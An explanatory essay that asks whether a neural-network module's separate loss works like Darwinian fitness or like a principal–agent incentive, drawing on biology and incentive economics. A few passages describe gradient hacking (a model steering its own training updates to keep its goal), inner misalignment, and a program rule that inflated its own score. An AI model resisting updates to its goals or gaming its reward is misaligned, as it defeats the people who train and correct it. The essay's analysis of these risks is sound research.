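# Whether a module's separate loss acts as Darwinian fitness or creates a principal–agent problem

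## What it means to train part of a network on its own loss

Engineers usually train a neural network on one loss, a number that measures how badly the whole network performs. They can also divide the network into modules and train each module on its own loss. Does that loss act on the module as Darwinian fitness acts on an organism, or does it make the module a kind of delegate, whose target can differ from the whole network's purpose?

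The answer matters because the two readings imply different dangers and remedies. If the loss is fitness, the danger is that a trait spreads because it benefits the module at the network's expense, and the natural remedy is to make modules survive or fail together. If the module is a delegate, the danger is a badly chosen target, and the remedy is to rewrite the target or check the module's work in some other way. Nobody seems to have compared the two readings in print, so anyone doing so has to assemble each from work mostly about other subjects.

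### One loss for every parameter

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters: adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that weight the signals passing from layer to layer. Training changes these numbers a little at a time. At each step the computer runs some examples through the network, computes the loss L, and works out the gradient ∇L, a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. It then moves each parameter the opposite way:

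new parameters = old parameters − η∇L

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

The hard part is computing ∇L for parameters deep inside the network, because they affect the output only through the layers after them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes backpropagation, which is still the standard method. The paper's loss was half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Backpropagation first computes how the loss depends on the output units, then uses the chain rule to compute how it depends on the layer below, and repeats this step down to the first layer. The task supplies desired values only for the output units, so a unit in the middle is adjusted only according to its effect on the final error. This is why *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale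 to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) describes the intermediate layers as only indirectly specified by a global objective.

Under a shared loss, every module's update depends on the modules after it. Suppose one module multiplies its input by a, and a second multiplies the result by b. With an input of 1, a = 2, b = 0.5 and a target of 4, the output is 1 and the error (output minus target) is −3. The gradient for a is the error times b, or −1.5, so a should rise. If b is −0.5 instead, the output is −1, the error is −5 and the gradient for a is +2.5, so a should fall, even though only the second module has changed.

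### Blocking the gradient

Engineers can cut the dependence with an operation called a stop-gradient. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) defines it as an operation that returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. Between two modules, it lets the second receive the first one's output but blocks the error signal from coming back. The first module then needs a loss at its own output to learn anything.

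Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, give the usual arrangement. For two modules f₁ and f₂, with sg for the stop-gradient, it comes to this:

h₁ = f₁(input), h₂ = f₂(sg(h₁))

L₁ = error of a guess that a small auxiliary network makes from h₁

L₂ = error of the network's real output, made from h₂

Training still minimises L₁ + L₂, so formally there is a single objective. But L₂ never changes a parameter of f₁, because no gradient passes from the second module to the first. In the toy example, suppose the first module's loss compares its output, 2, directly with the target, 4. The gradient for a is then −2, so a rises whatever b is. With b at −0.5, that is the wrong direction for the current network, although in a network this small the second module soon corrects the sign of b.

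Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, write the two learning signals side by side. At the first module's output they are:

backpropagation: M₁ᵀ Wᵀ δ

separate loss: J₁ᵀ W₁ᵀ δ₁

In the upper line, δ is the error in the network's final scores, W is the readout (the linear map that produces those scores), and M₁ describes how the last internal state responds to h₁ through all the deeper modules. The lower line has the same three factors, each taken from the auxiliary network instead. SOLO restores W by having every auxiliary network predict through a read-only copy of it from the previous training step. Earlier modules therefore receive information about the final module, but no gradient from it. Gradient isolation doesn't make modules independent, because even without SOLO's shared readout, each module takes the previous module's output as its input.

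A module with a separate loss can still learn the same task as the whole network. In most of Moon and colleagues' experiments, every block learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), as the whole network does. The losses differ in where training measures the error and which parameters it updates in response.

### Why engineers do it

The most practical reason to give a module its own loss is to save memory. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so each layer must store its own until the error has come back through all the later layers. The layer also cannot update until then, a bottleneck called update locking. A module with its own loss can update at once and free its memory. In an image network that Löwe and colleagues divided into three modules, training the first module alone took 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 7.0 for all three together.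 When Moon and colleagues split a language model of 400 million parameters into four blocks, peak memory per worker fell from 29.2 gibibytes to between 14.5 and 15.8. Modules can also train in parallel on separate machines that exchange only forward signals, which suits weakly connected computers. Training with separate losses usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

*Prometheus Mind* (2026) adds a memory to a frozen language model through eleven small adapters with different jobs. It reports that training all eleven jointly collapsed to near-random performance, while training each one alone, on a simple proxy task with 50 to 200 examples, produced a working system. With a joint loss, a wrong final answer did not show whether extraction, storage, retrieval or injection had failed. The developers observed this during development and ran no controlled comparison.

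The remaining motive is biological. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of computation in the branches of neurons, repeats the standard objection that backpropagation requires symmetric feedback pathways and the transport of error signals across layers. Learning from locally available signals avoids both requirements.

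### The main forms

Layer-wise training is the simplest case. Belilovsky and colleagues built image classifiers one layer at a time. They trained a layer together with a temporary classifier, fixed the layer's parameters, and put the next layer on top. In their survey *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021), Duan and Príncipe call the loss for the earlier part of such a network a "proxy objective", meaning one that does not involve the later part's trainable parameters. They use the phrase as an optimisation term, though it will be familiar to readers of work on delegation.

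Engineers add auxiliary losses to the main loss to encourage some useful property. The networks in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) have an extra classifier branching off a middle layer, and training minimises a weighted sum of that classifier's loss and the final classifier's loss. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and an auxiliary loss penalises uneven use of the experts.

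In hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards at more than one level, the modules are policies, or rules for choosing what to do. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a manager that sets a direction in the system's internal map of situations and a worker that picks the moves in a video game. The worker earns an internal reward based on how closely recent changes on that map align with the directions set. No gradient passes between manager and worker, and the manager learns from the game's reward alone. The designers could have trained the whole system end to end, but chose not to because the manager's goals would then have become internal variables with no particular meaning.

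Separate value learners, or critics, estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use three networks, each with its own loss: a world model predicts what will happen, a critic predicts returns, and an actor chooses actions. The critic's estimate enters the actor's loss behind a stop-gradient, so training cannot lower the actor's loss by changing the critic. Language models are sometimes trained with a separate critic too. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for computer-terminal tasks whose critic is a second full-size network with fifteen times the agent's learning rate. This approach has become less common, though. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning systems mostly compare several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value network.

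### Own loss, own gradient, own survival

In these systems, it is easy to confuse three things: a module having its own loss, a module receiving gradients only from that loss, and a module being copied or deleted based on its own performance.

A middle layer under deep supervision has its own loss, but its gradient is not isolated, because the extra loss also changes all the layers before it and the main loss changes the layer too. Belilovsky and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their method with auxiliary objectives that only stabilise end-to-end training. The last block in a gradient-isolated network is the reverse case, since it receives only one gradient, but that gradient comes from the loss of the whole network. The worker in Vezhnevets and colleagues has a mixed objective, which adds a reward for following directions to the game's reward.

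None of these systems keeps or removes a module based on its results. Gradient descent alters one set of parameters in place, so training corrects a block with a high loss instead of removing it and makes no extra copies of a block with a low loss. Engineers normally discard the auxiliary networks at the end, but they discard all of them, regardless of performance, because the finished model doesn't use them. Other methods, such as evolutionary algorithms, do copy and delete candidates based on performance. This difference matters for the fitness reading because the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require variants that differ in how many descendants they leave. The delegation reading requires less, since economists' incentive theory starts from a task, someone who carries it out, and a measure of the result.

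### Learned goals and two kinds of gap

The comparison is interesting because of a worry about what a model ends up pursuing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. The training procedure is an optimizer, which the paper calls the base optimizer. If it produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers write the base objective, but no one writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the model's internal search came to use.

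Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the base objective, which training optimizes, and the mesa-objective, which the trained network itself optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the outer alignment problem, a mismatch between the base objective and what the programmers intended. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that implements an optimization process, and they warn against taking it to mean a subsystem or a subagent. Having a separate loss does not make a module a mesa-optimizer, and a network trained entirely on one shared loss may be one.

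Two gaps need separate names. A specification gap is the difference between a module's separate loss and the objective for the whole network. For example, a telephone helpline may want callers' problems solved but rate its clerks on calls finished per hour, which rewards them for hurrying people off the line. A learned-goal gap is the difference between the loss that trained a module or model and what it has come to pursue. This gap can arise even if the helpline accurately rates clerks on problems solved. If a password reset solves nearly every problem during a new clerk's training month, the clerk may come to treat the reset as the point of the call, and later reset the password of a caller whose bill is wrong. Inner misalignment is a learned-goal gap in a trained model that pursues goals.

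The load-balancing loss in mixture-of-experts models is an example of the first kind of divergence, although it is an auxiliary loss added to the shared one, not strictly a separate loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that too little weight on this loss leaves the experts' workloads uneven, while too much makes the model worse at predicting text. To illustrate the learned-goal gap, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained with rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go for the red objects.

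An engineer can look for a specification gap before training starts by asking what would score well on the module's loss and still harm the network. The learned-goal gap is harder to catch because models with different goals can have the same training loss. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger used a similar maze, with a green arrow at the exit, and pointed out that a model heading for the arrow and a model heading for the exit behave identically as long as the arrow stays there.

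## The case for reading a module's loss as fitness

Treating a module's loss as its fitness means treating training as a kind of natural selection. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) sets out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness must be heritable, so that parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though it also offers two new formulations.

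The list doesn't mention organisms, and Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. They don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still favours the one that divides faster. The entities don't have to be alive either. In test-tube experiments that Lewontin describes, an enzyme copied RNA molecules and occasionally made mistakes. One mistake produced a variant that resisted a substance that interfered with the copying. With the substance present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute.

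An entity is a unit of selection if its variants spread or disappear because of heritable differences among them. Philosophers have since distinguished several meanings of the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment as cohesive wholes and so cause some replicators to leave more copies than others. *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* argues that heritability should not be part of the definition. The first point that matters for the fitness reading is that a part of an organism can be a unit of selection, as well as the organism itself.

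A part can replicate without being a unit of selection. Kinetosomes, the small bodies at the base of the hairs that some single-celled organisms use to swim, copy themselves and influence the shape of the cell. But Lewontin knew of no evidence that different variants of them multiply at different rates inside one cell. Kinetosomes therefore have a shared fate, meaning that a variant survives or spreads only through its effect on how the whole organism performs.

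### Parts that gain at the whole's expense

Genes usually share a fate too. Most animals and plants carry two versions, or alleles, of each gene. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally passes each allele to half of them, so an allele can leave more copies only if the organism leaves more offspring. According to *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, this even split helps selection favor the best alleles, because each has a fair chance to be tested.

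Some alleles, called meiotic drivers, get into more than half of the offspring. One of the best known is the *t*-haplotype, a stretch of a chromosome in house mice. When a male carries one copy, 90% to 100% of his offspring inherit it. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* gives the likely mechanism. Genes in the stretch make products that can reach all of the male's sperm and disrupt a protein needed for swimming. The stretch also contains a protective version of that protein, which stays inside the sperm that carry it. The other sperm swim badly and fertilize few eggs.

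The *t*-haplotype has also accumulated mutations that kill or sterilise mice with two copies, which keeps it to at most about 30% of the mice in a population. Below that limit, a driver can spread while harming its carriers. Suppose an ordinary male fathers ten pups, and an allele he carries in one copy reaches five of them on average. If a driver reaches 95% of his pups but cuts their number to six, it reaches 5.7 on average, a gain of 0.7 even though the mouse has four fewer offspring. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* states the general rule that variants that raise their own rate of transmission spread even if they are neutral or harmful to the organism.

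Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own DNA. In many flowering plants, they pass to the next generation only through seeds, although the plant also makes pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production therefore doesn't reduce the mitochondria's transmission, and if the plant puts the saved energy into seeds, the mutation spreads. Genes in the cell nucleus are also passed on through pollen, so selection favours nuclear genes that block the mutation and restore fertility. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* describes this conflict, and *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility* reports such male sterility in more than 150 plant species.

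In both cases, a part's spread to the next generation depends only partly on the success of the whole. Mitochondria, for instance, still need a plant that lives long enough to set seed. Lewontin gives an example from the mould *Aspergillus*. Mutant particles in its cells suppress the normal ones and multiply, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection within each mould favours the mutant particles, while selection among moulds favours the normal ones, and the two pressures balance so that the mixture persists.

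### From organelles to modules

Under a shared loss, training continues to change what a part of a network does as long as a small change would reduce the whole network's error. In this respect, a shared loss resembles fair meiosis. If a module instead has a separate loss and a stop-gradient, training keeps whatever lowers the module's own loss, even a feature that hurts later modules.

In the toy network from earlier, suppose the first module's multiplier, a, has reached the target of 4, so its separate loss is zero and a stops changing. If the second module's multiplier, b, is −0.5 at that moment, the network outputs −2, and a shared loss would still push a down, with a gradient of +3.

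On the fitness reading, a separate loss lets a module persist because of what benefits the module itself, as inheritance through seeds does for a plant's mitochondria. The module doesn't need goals for this to happen, just as mitochondria can end pollen production without a plan. The pieces of this argument come from people in AI safety who compare gradient descent with evolution more generally and say little about separately trained modules.

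One of those comparisons concerns gradient hacking, the possibility that a model, or part of one, could influence its own training updates. A mesa-optimizer might work out that training could change its goal, and then adjust its performance to steer the changes. The nearest biological parallel is a cancer, a line of cells that escapes the body's controls. Some circuits might also persist without any such reasoning, simply because they are hard for gradient descent to rewrite, as a meiotic driver persists in a population. They might later become better at resisting updates, perhaps by drawing on parts of the model that do reason about training.

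The comparison comes with a prediction that update-resistant parts should be more common where something shields part of the model from updates, either because backpropagation doesn't run through the whole network or because disturbing that part would raise the loss. The first condition describes a gradient-isolated module fairly well, and it is the closest this literature comes to a claim about separate losses. But such a module is shielded only from the other modules' errors, and its own loss still changes it. The second condition can hold in any network, including one trained on a single shared loss. The prediction is also speculative, and no experiment accompanies it.

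The closest thing to an observed case comes from outside neural networks. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, gave each of its rules of thumb a score called Worth. One rule entered itself as the discoverer of other rules, and its Worth became very high. A rule's Worth could therefore rise without any benefit to the program.

Biology also has a safeguard that gradient descent lacks. In each generation, recombination shuffles alleles into new combinations, so an allele usually does best if it works well with many others. Recombination also breaks up groups of genes that gain only by staying together. A sperm-killing driver depends on such a group, because a chromosome with the poison but without the antidote would disable the sperm that carry it. The *t*-haplotype stays intact because inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome, suppress recombination there. In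 a neural network, the same parameters stay together throughout training.

A second line of thought, called coalitional Darwinism, concerns how parts come to share a fate. It starts from the fact that chance affects how many offspring each organism leaves, so in a population of N, selection cannot reliably act on fitness differences much smaller than 1/N. If organisms live in many separate patches and can either cooperate or exploit one another, exploiters do best within a patch, but cooperative patches do better than the rest. Over time a patch may evolve ways to exclude exploiters and suppress new ones, until its members can only reproduce together. The patch is then a unit of selection, and its members act as something like its genome.

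The policing never becomes perfect, because selection on wholes is coarser than selection on parts. Suppose there are a million parts and a thousand wholes, and a mutation gives a part a 0.01% advantage but puts the whole at a 0.01% disadvantage. Those effects are large enough for selection among the parts to favour the mutation, but too small for selection among the wholes to remove it. Mild conflict should therefore persist even inside a well-integrated organism. Parts with more influence over the whole can do more damage, so they should face stricter policing.

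This is meant to apply eventually to circuits in language models, where circuits that detect anomalies might do the policing, but the worked examples so far are biological. For the fitness reading, the useful idea is that shared fate comes in degrees and needs a mechanism to maintain it. A shared loss provides that mechanism from the start, and a stop-gradient partly removes it.

### A gradient step from mutation and selection

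All of this assumes that gradient descent resembles selection closely enough for lessons about one to apply to the other. A mathematical argument supports this assumption. In its simplest version, x is a list of numbers, which can stand for a genome or a network's parameters, and f(x) is its score. A parent at x produces an exact copy and a mutant at x + ε, where ε is a small random change. One of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant is chosen with probability S(d), where d = f(x + ε) − f(x) is its advantage in score, and S never falls as d rises.

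For a tiny mutation, d is close to ε·∇f(x), the slope of the score in the direction of the mutation. If S is smooth, S(d) is then close to S(0) + S′(0)d. Averaging over mutations that are equally likely in every direction, with variance σ² in each parameter, gives:

average change in x ≈ S′(0) σ² ∇f(x)

So the average step points along the gradient of the score. If the score rises towards the east and is level from north to south, mutants to the north and south win equally often, and their effects cancel. Mutants to the east win more often than those to the west, so the average moves east. When f is the negative of a loss, the average step is a step of gradient descent on that loss.

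The derivation makes six assumptions, none of which natural selection fully satisfies. The score must stay fixed, whereas in nature an organism's prospects depend on competitors that are also changing. The genome must be a fixed number of continuous quantities, but DNA is a discrete code. Mutations must be equally likely in all directions, or the average step will be biased towards the more common ones. They must also be infinitesimal, because larger ones give only an approximate slope.

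There are two ways to relax the remaining two assumptions, a population of one or two and no exchange of genes between lineages. First, a larger population behaves the same way if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next appears. Second, several mutations can spread at once if genes eventually mix through the entire population, so that each mutation succeeds or fails separately. The second way still requires that mutations be infinitesimal, so that none affects the prospects of the others, and that the population not split into separate species.

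Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closely related result for neural networks. Their procedure keeps one network and adds an independent random number, with variance σ², to every weight. If the loss U doesn't rise, the new weights stay. If it rises by ΔU, they stay with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. For small mutations, the weights follow this equation:

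dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. With β = 200 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.01. The factor of one half appears because the test can reject only uphill mutations, which are half of the total. When β is infinite, the test rejects every uphill mutation, and the average step still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In simulations, the correspondence also appeared with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. Whitelam and colleagues point out that it does not require a population.

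That last point supports the mathematical argument but weakens the biological one. In biology, fitness is an expected number of descendants or an expected change in a type's share of the population. The score f in the first derivation is neither, because it influences which of two candidates survives, and the parent always leaves exactly one successor. The probability of moving from one x to the next is closer to biological fitness than f is.

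The noise differs too. In ordinary training, it comes from estimating the gradient on a small random batch of examples. Suppose each example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, but the pushes average to zero over the whole dataset. A batch will then move the two parameters together. In the mutation model, the true gradient for these parameters is zero, so they drift independently.

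A defender of the derivation can reply that "fitness" originally meant how well an organism suited its environment, which is roughly what f measures. If the environment varied at random, it could produce the same correlated noise as a batch of examples. The step size in the derivation depends on the steepness of the slope, unlike in plain gradient descent, but many practical optimizers also adjust their step sizes.

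These replies are reasonable for a simplified model, but accepting them means giving up the claim that the two processes are strictly equivalent. They also do not answer a deeper objection. The mutations have no preferred direction and are too small to reveal anything about the score except its slope, so the average step can only follow the gradient. The same is true of almost any procedure that tries small random changes and favours the better ones, so the result shows little about what is special to natural selection.

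### Attempts at a closer match

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, takes a more general approach. Frank starts from the Price equation, an identity that divides any change in a population's average into parts, and arrives at:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters (or, in biology, in the average traits), and f is a force, usually the slope of performance. M is a metric that rescales movement in different directions, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the population's traits, because selection can move a population only in directions in which its members vary. In Newton's method, M comes from the curvature of the function being optimized. Stochastic gradient descent relies on the force, and Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, adds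 momentum and a metric that adapts during training.

Frank says explicitly that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It covers both populations and single parameter vectors, though for a single vector another measure of curvature replaces the covariance matrix. That breadth limits how much the law can support the fitness reading. If nearly every learning algorithm fits the formula, the fact that gradient descent fits it is no evidence that anything in a network undergoes selection.

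Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank's law on similar grounds, as a scheme for classifying algorithms that cannot show which of them faithfully simulate evolution. Grimmer also objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from statistical physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and that their result is of no scientific use to an evolutionary biologist. Grimmer's own derivation begins with a population. Each genotype has a fitness F that combines its chance of survival with its number of offspring. Selection multiplies the number of individuals with each genotype by F, and mutation then spreads the offspring out a little. If the population is a narrow bell curve with variance σ², its average moves by:

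σ² ∇log F

This is gradient descent on the loss L = −log F, where F is fitness and the population's variance is the learning rate. Doubling fitness lowers the loss by about 0.69.

To keep the bell curve narrow, Grimmer follows one randomly chosen subpopulation from each generation to the next, and the random choice adds noise. If each mutation has variance μ², the variance of the noise must be μ² minus the increase in σ² since the previous generation. A falling learning rate therefore brings extra noise, and a learning rate cannot rise by more than μ² per generation. With this noise, stochastic gradient descent is a valid simulation of an evolving lineage, and so is Adam if its momentum term is changed.

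Grimmer's version addresses much of the earlier criticism. F is fitness in the biologist's sense, and it can vary from one generation to the next, as the batch of examples varies from one training step to the next. But engineers would have to add the prescribed noise to their usual algorithms. The population is also hypothetical, since a training run creates only one of its lineages.

All of these results concern complete parameter vectors. Whitelam and colleagues mutate every weight at once and use a single loss to accept or reject all the changes together. If a mutation improves one module and damages another, only the net effect determines whether it is kept. The modules therefore share the same fate, which a separate loss is supposed to prevent. Grimmer's assumptions allow even less conflict between parts, because reproduction is asexual and an offspring inherits its whole genome as if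 it were a single indivisible allele. No meiotic driver could exist in such a population, because no gene could leave more copies than the rest of its genome.

The same mathematics can describe one module if x stands for that module's parameters and f for the negative of its separate loss. This works as well for the first module in a gradient-isolated network as it does for a complete network. A later module's loss shifts whenever the modules before it change, so f isn't fixed. In both cases the module takes the place of the whole organism, so the mathematical model contains no larger whole that the module could harm.

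## The case for reading a module as a delegate with a proxy objective

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Delegation involves two objectives, because the principal wants the task done and the agent does it for its own reasons. A principal–agent problem arises when the agent's incentives lead it to do something other than what the principal wants. On the delegation reading, the engineer is the principal, the module is the agent, and the module's separate loss is the incentive.

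The loss for the whole network represents what the engineer wants, so this reading includes the larger whole that a module might harm. The mathematics of selection leaves that whole out when it describes one module alone. Calling a module an agent is partly a figure of speech, but the central argument requires only a purpose, a measure, and something that changes in response to the measure.

### Hidden action

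Much of the early theory concerns moral hazard, which arises when the principal cannot see the agent's work. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) explains that no court could enforce a promise of effort that nobody can verify, so the principal has to tie payment to the result. The contract must leave the agent at least as well off as going elsewhere would, and it must make the effort the principal is counting on the agent's best choice.

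Tying pay to results exposes an agent to bad luck, but a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed this trade-off for an agent who dislikes both effort and risk. In one example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's expected running time. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 for one unit of effort. Because the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the pay has to rise with the running time, and the repairman supplies only half a unit. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

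Little of this applies directly to a module. A module has no dislike of work or risk, and the training code can read every number it computes. Economists later found a problem that applies much better to modules. Incentives can fail even when the agent doesn't mind risk, because the measure of its performance leaves out part of what the principal values.

### Tasks without a measure

Supporters of tying teachers' pay to test scores expect it to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents can be right, because when a job has several tasks, incentive pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

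In their clearest result, a builder remodelling a house can work on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or on courtesy and detail, which the homeowner cannot. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder neglects courtesy and detail entirely. The builder enjoys working up to a point, so will put in some hours for a fixed wage and divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the hours into speed, because an hour spent on detail is just as tiring but earns nothing extra. The best contract in this case is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

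The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same attention. If teaching basic skills also made higher-level thinking easier to teach, rewarding test scores would be more attractive. A module could face either situation. It has a limited number of units, so features that lower its own loss may crowd out information that later modules need, but those features may be useful to later modules too. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in a particular network.

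A fixed wage has no counterpart in training, since a module without a loss learns nothing. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies translates more easily. They found that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, and use strong incentives only for the easily measured work. An engineer's comparable decision is where to divide the network. A world model like the one in Hafner and colleagues' system has a natural measure, which is how well it predicts what will happen next. A middle block in a language model has no such obvious measure, because it prepares material for the blocks after it.

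### The angle between a measure and its purpose

Employees often do what their pay rewards, even when the company wanted something else. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones.

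Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Without risk, the mathematics is short. Gibbons works through a version of it for an agent who can take two actions, a₁ and a₂, which together form the vector a:

value to the principal = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measured performance = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

cost of effort to the agent = |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2

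The vector f gives each action's value to the principal, and g gives each action's effect on the measure. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) credits this basic model to Feltham and Xie (1994).

Suppose the principal pays a salary plus a bonus of β for each unit of measured performance. The agent then chooses the actions that make β(g·a) − |a|²/2 as large as possible, which gives:

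a = βg

The agent therefore works in the direction of g, whatever f may be, and the bonus rate affects only how hard. The total surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is:

β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2

The surplus is largest when the bonus rate is β = (f·g)/|g|², which equals (|f|/|g|) cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. At that rate, the surplus is |f|² cos²θ/2. If the principal could specify the actions directly, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of |f|²/2. The best bonus therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of the maximum surplus.

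Take f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), so both actions are equally valuable but only a₁ counts towards the bonus. The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the best bonus rate is 1. The agent chooses a = (1, 0), which produces a value of 1 at a cost of 1/2, leaving a surplus of 1/2. Specifying a = (1, 1) would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1. The distorted measure therefore loses half of the possible surplus, even at the best bonus rate.

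A measure can also reward work that is of no use to the principal. With f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the agent splits effort evenly between useful work and work that only raises the score. The angle is again 45 degrees, and half the surplus is lost. At 60 degrees, the best bonus recovers only a quarter of the surplus, and at 90 degrees it recovers none. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) follows Baker in defining a measure's congruence with the principal's payoff as the cosine of this angle.

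A stronger bonus increases the loss from the distortion. In the example with f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), raising the bonus rate from 1 to 2 reduces the surplus to zero, and raising it to 3 produces a loss of 1.5. The agent still does some useful work, but does far more of the rewarded action than is worth the effort. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that it is usually best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms. He cites the bank Wells Fargo, where strong but misaligned bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

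Gibbons also warns against judging a measure by its correlation with the principal's payoff rather than by whether it encourages valuable actions. A division's earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but managers paid on earnings would still neglect long-term work that the share price reflects. Similarly, a module's loss and the whole network's loss may both fall steadily during training, but this doesn't show that a particular change to the module helped the network.

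### From bonuses to gradients

In training, the parameters of a module take the place of the agent's actions. Let ℓ be the module's separate loss and L the loss for the whole network, and take both gradients over this module's parameters only. A training step of size η changes those parameters by −η∇ℓ. For a small step, the effect on the whole network's loss is:

change in L ≈ −η ∇L·∇ℓ = −η |∇L| |∇ℓ| cos θ

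Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Improving the module's score also improves the network if θ is less than 90 degrees, but makes the network worse if θ is more than 90 degrees.

Suppose the module has two parameters, with ∇ℓ = (2, 1), ∇L = (1, −3) and η = 0.1. The step lowers the parameters by 0.2 and 0.1. The module's loss falls by about 0.1 × (2×2 + 1×1) = 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is 2×1 + 1×(−3) = −1, so the whole network's loss L rises by about 0.1. The change to the first parameter lowers L by about 0.2, but the change to the second raises it by about 0.3.

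Nothing here requires a population, copying or inheritance. The calculation describes one module and one ordinary step of gradient descent.

Baker's cos²θ also has an exact counterpart if L has the same upward curvature k in every direction. A step of size η down the module's gradient then changes L by −η∇L·∇ℓ + kη²|∇ℓ|²/2. With the best step size, this lowers L by |∇L|² cos²θ/(2k). The best step down ∇L itself lowers L by |∇L|²/(2k), so the module's gradient recovers a share cos²θ of the possible improvement. Curvature limits how far it is worth going in one direction, as the cost of effort does in the employment model. In real networks, L curves differently in different directions, so the exact share no longer holds.

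Baker's principal accounts for the distortion when setting the bonus, and would drop or reverse a bonus that encouraged harmful work. But an engineer normally chooses the learning rate without measuring the angle θ, and training keeps following the module's gradient even when θ exceeds 90 degrees.

The distortion in a module's loss also depends on the rest of the network, so the angle can change while the module stays the same. In the toy network from earlier, with the first multiplier at 2, the first module's separate loss produces the same update whether the second module multiplies by 0.5 or by −0.5. With a step of size 0.1, that update lowers L by about 0.3 when the second multiplier is 0.5 and raises it by about 0.5 when it is −0.5.

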